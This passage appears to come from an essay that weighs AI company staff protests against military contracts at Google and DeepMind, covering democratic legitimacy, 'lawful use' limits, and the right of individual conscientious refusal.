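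These protests also address a different concern from the fear of losing control of AI. Liguori resigned over what the American and Israeli armed forces were doing with Google's products. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States worried more about AI's threat to human survival than about contracts with war departments. Both concerns could draw staff into a union, but they lead to different demands. A right to refuse work on targeting software would not affect the training of the next Gemini model, and the more than 1,000 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did not ask anyone to give up military work.

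### Who should decide defence policy

The objection that nobody elected AI staff is especially strong in defence. A company that sells AI to the military on condition that it approves each use takes some of the elected government's authority over the armed forces. Its employees do too, if they can make the company refuse. The problem would be worst in wartime, when soldiers might depend on a model that its maker could restrict or withdraw during an operation. The appeals court in Anthropic's case accepted that something close to this was a risk. The objection is stronger still for the DeepMind protesters, because many of them live in London, are not American citizens, and cannot vote in the country whose defence policy they are trying to change.

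Protesting staff can reply that they are not making policy for the United States. The Pentagon remained free to buy from other companies, and did. Governments routinely buy goods on agreed terms, and a seller who declines some terms does not take control of military policy. This reply works well when there are many suppliers, but it would be much weaker if one company had a model that nobody else could match, or if staff everywhere refused together. The protesters can therefore defend their refusal as harmless to democracy only while the government can still get what it wants elsewhere, and those who hope to restrain a whole country need another defence.

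A better argument is that limiting military use to what is "lawful" restricts less than it seems to. Congress has passed no general law on autonomous weapons. The main American rule is a Pentagon directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which the department can rewrite on its own. Surveillance law is older than the technology, and government lawyers sometimes interpret it in secret. A company that accepts every lawful use therefore accepts whatever the executive branch decides the law allows. When staff object in public, they give legislators and voters a reason to examine a question that officials would otherwise settle among themselves. Kirsch's complaint about oversight at Google would matter even to someone who wanted the Pentagon to have the best AI available.

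An individual's refusal to do military work is easier to justify than a demand that the whole company stop doing it. Democracies have long excused conscientious objectors from fighting, even in wars that most voters supported, and a civilian engineer has a stronger claim than a conscript. The DeepMind organisers' demand for a right of moral refusal rests on this principle, and a government could accept it with little disruption, since someone else would usually do the work. Their demand that Google end its military contracts needs more than an appeal to conscience, because it would also bind shareholders, customers and colleagues who disagree with them.
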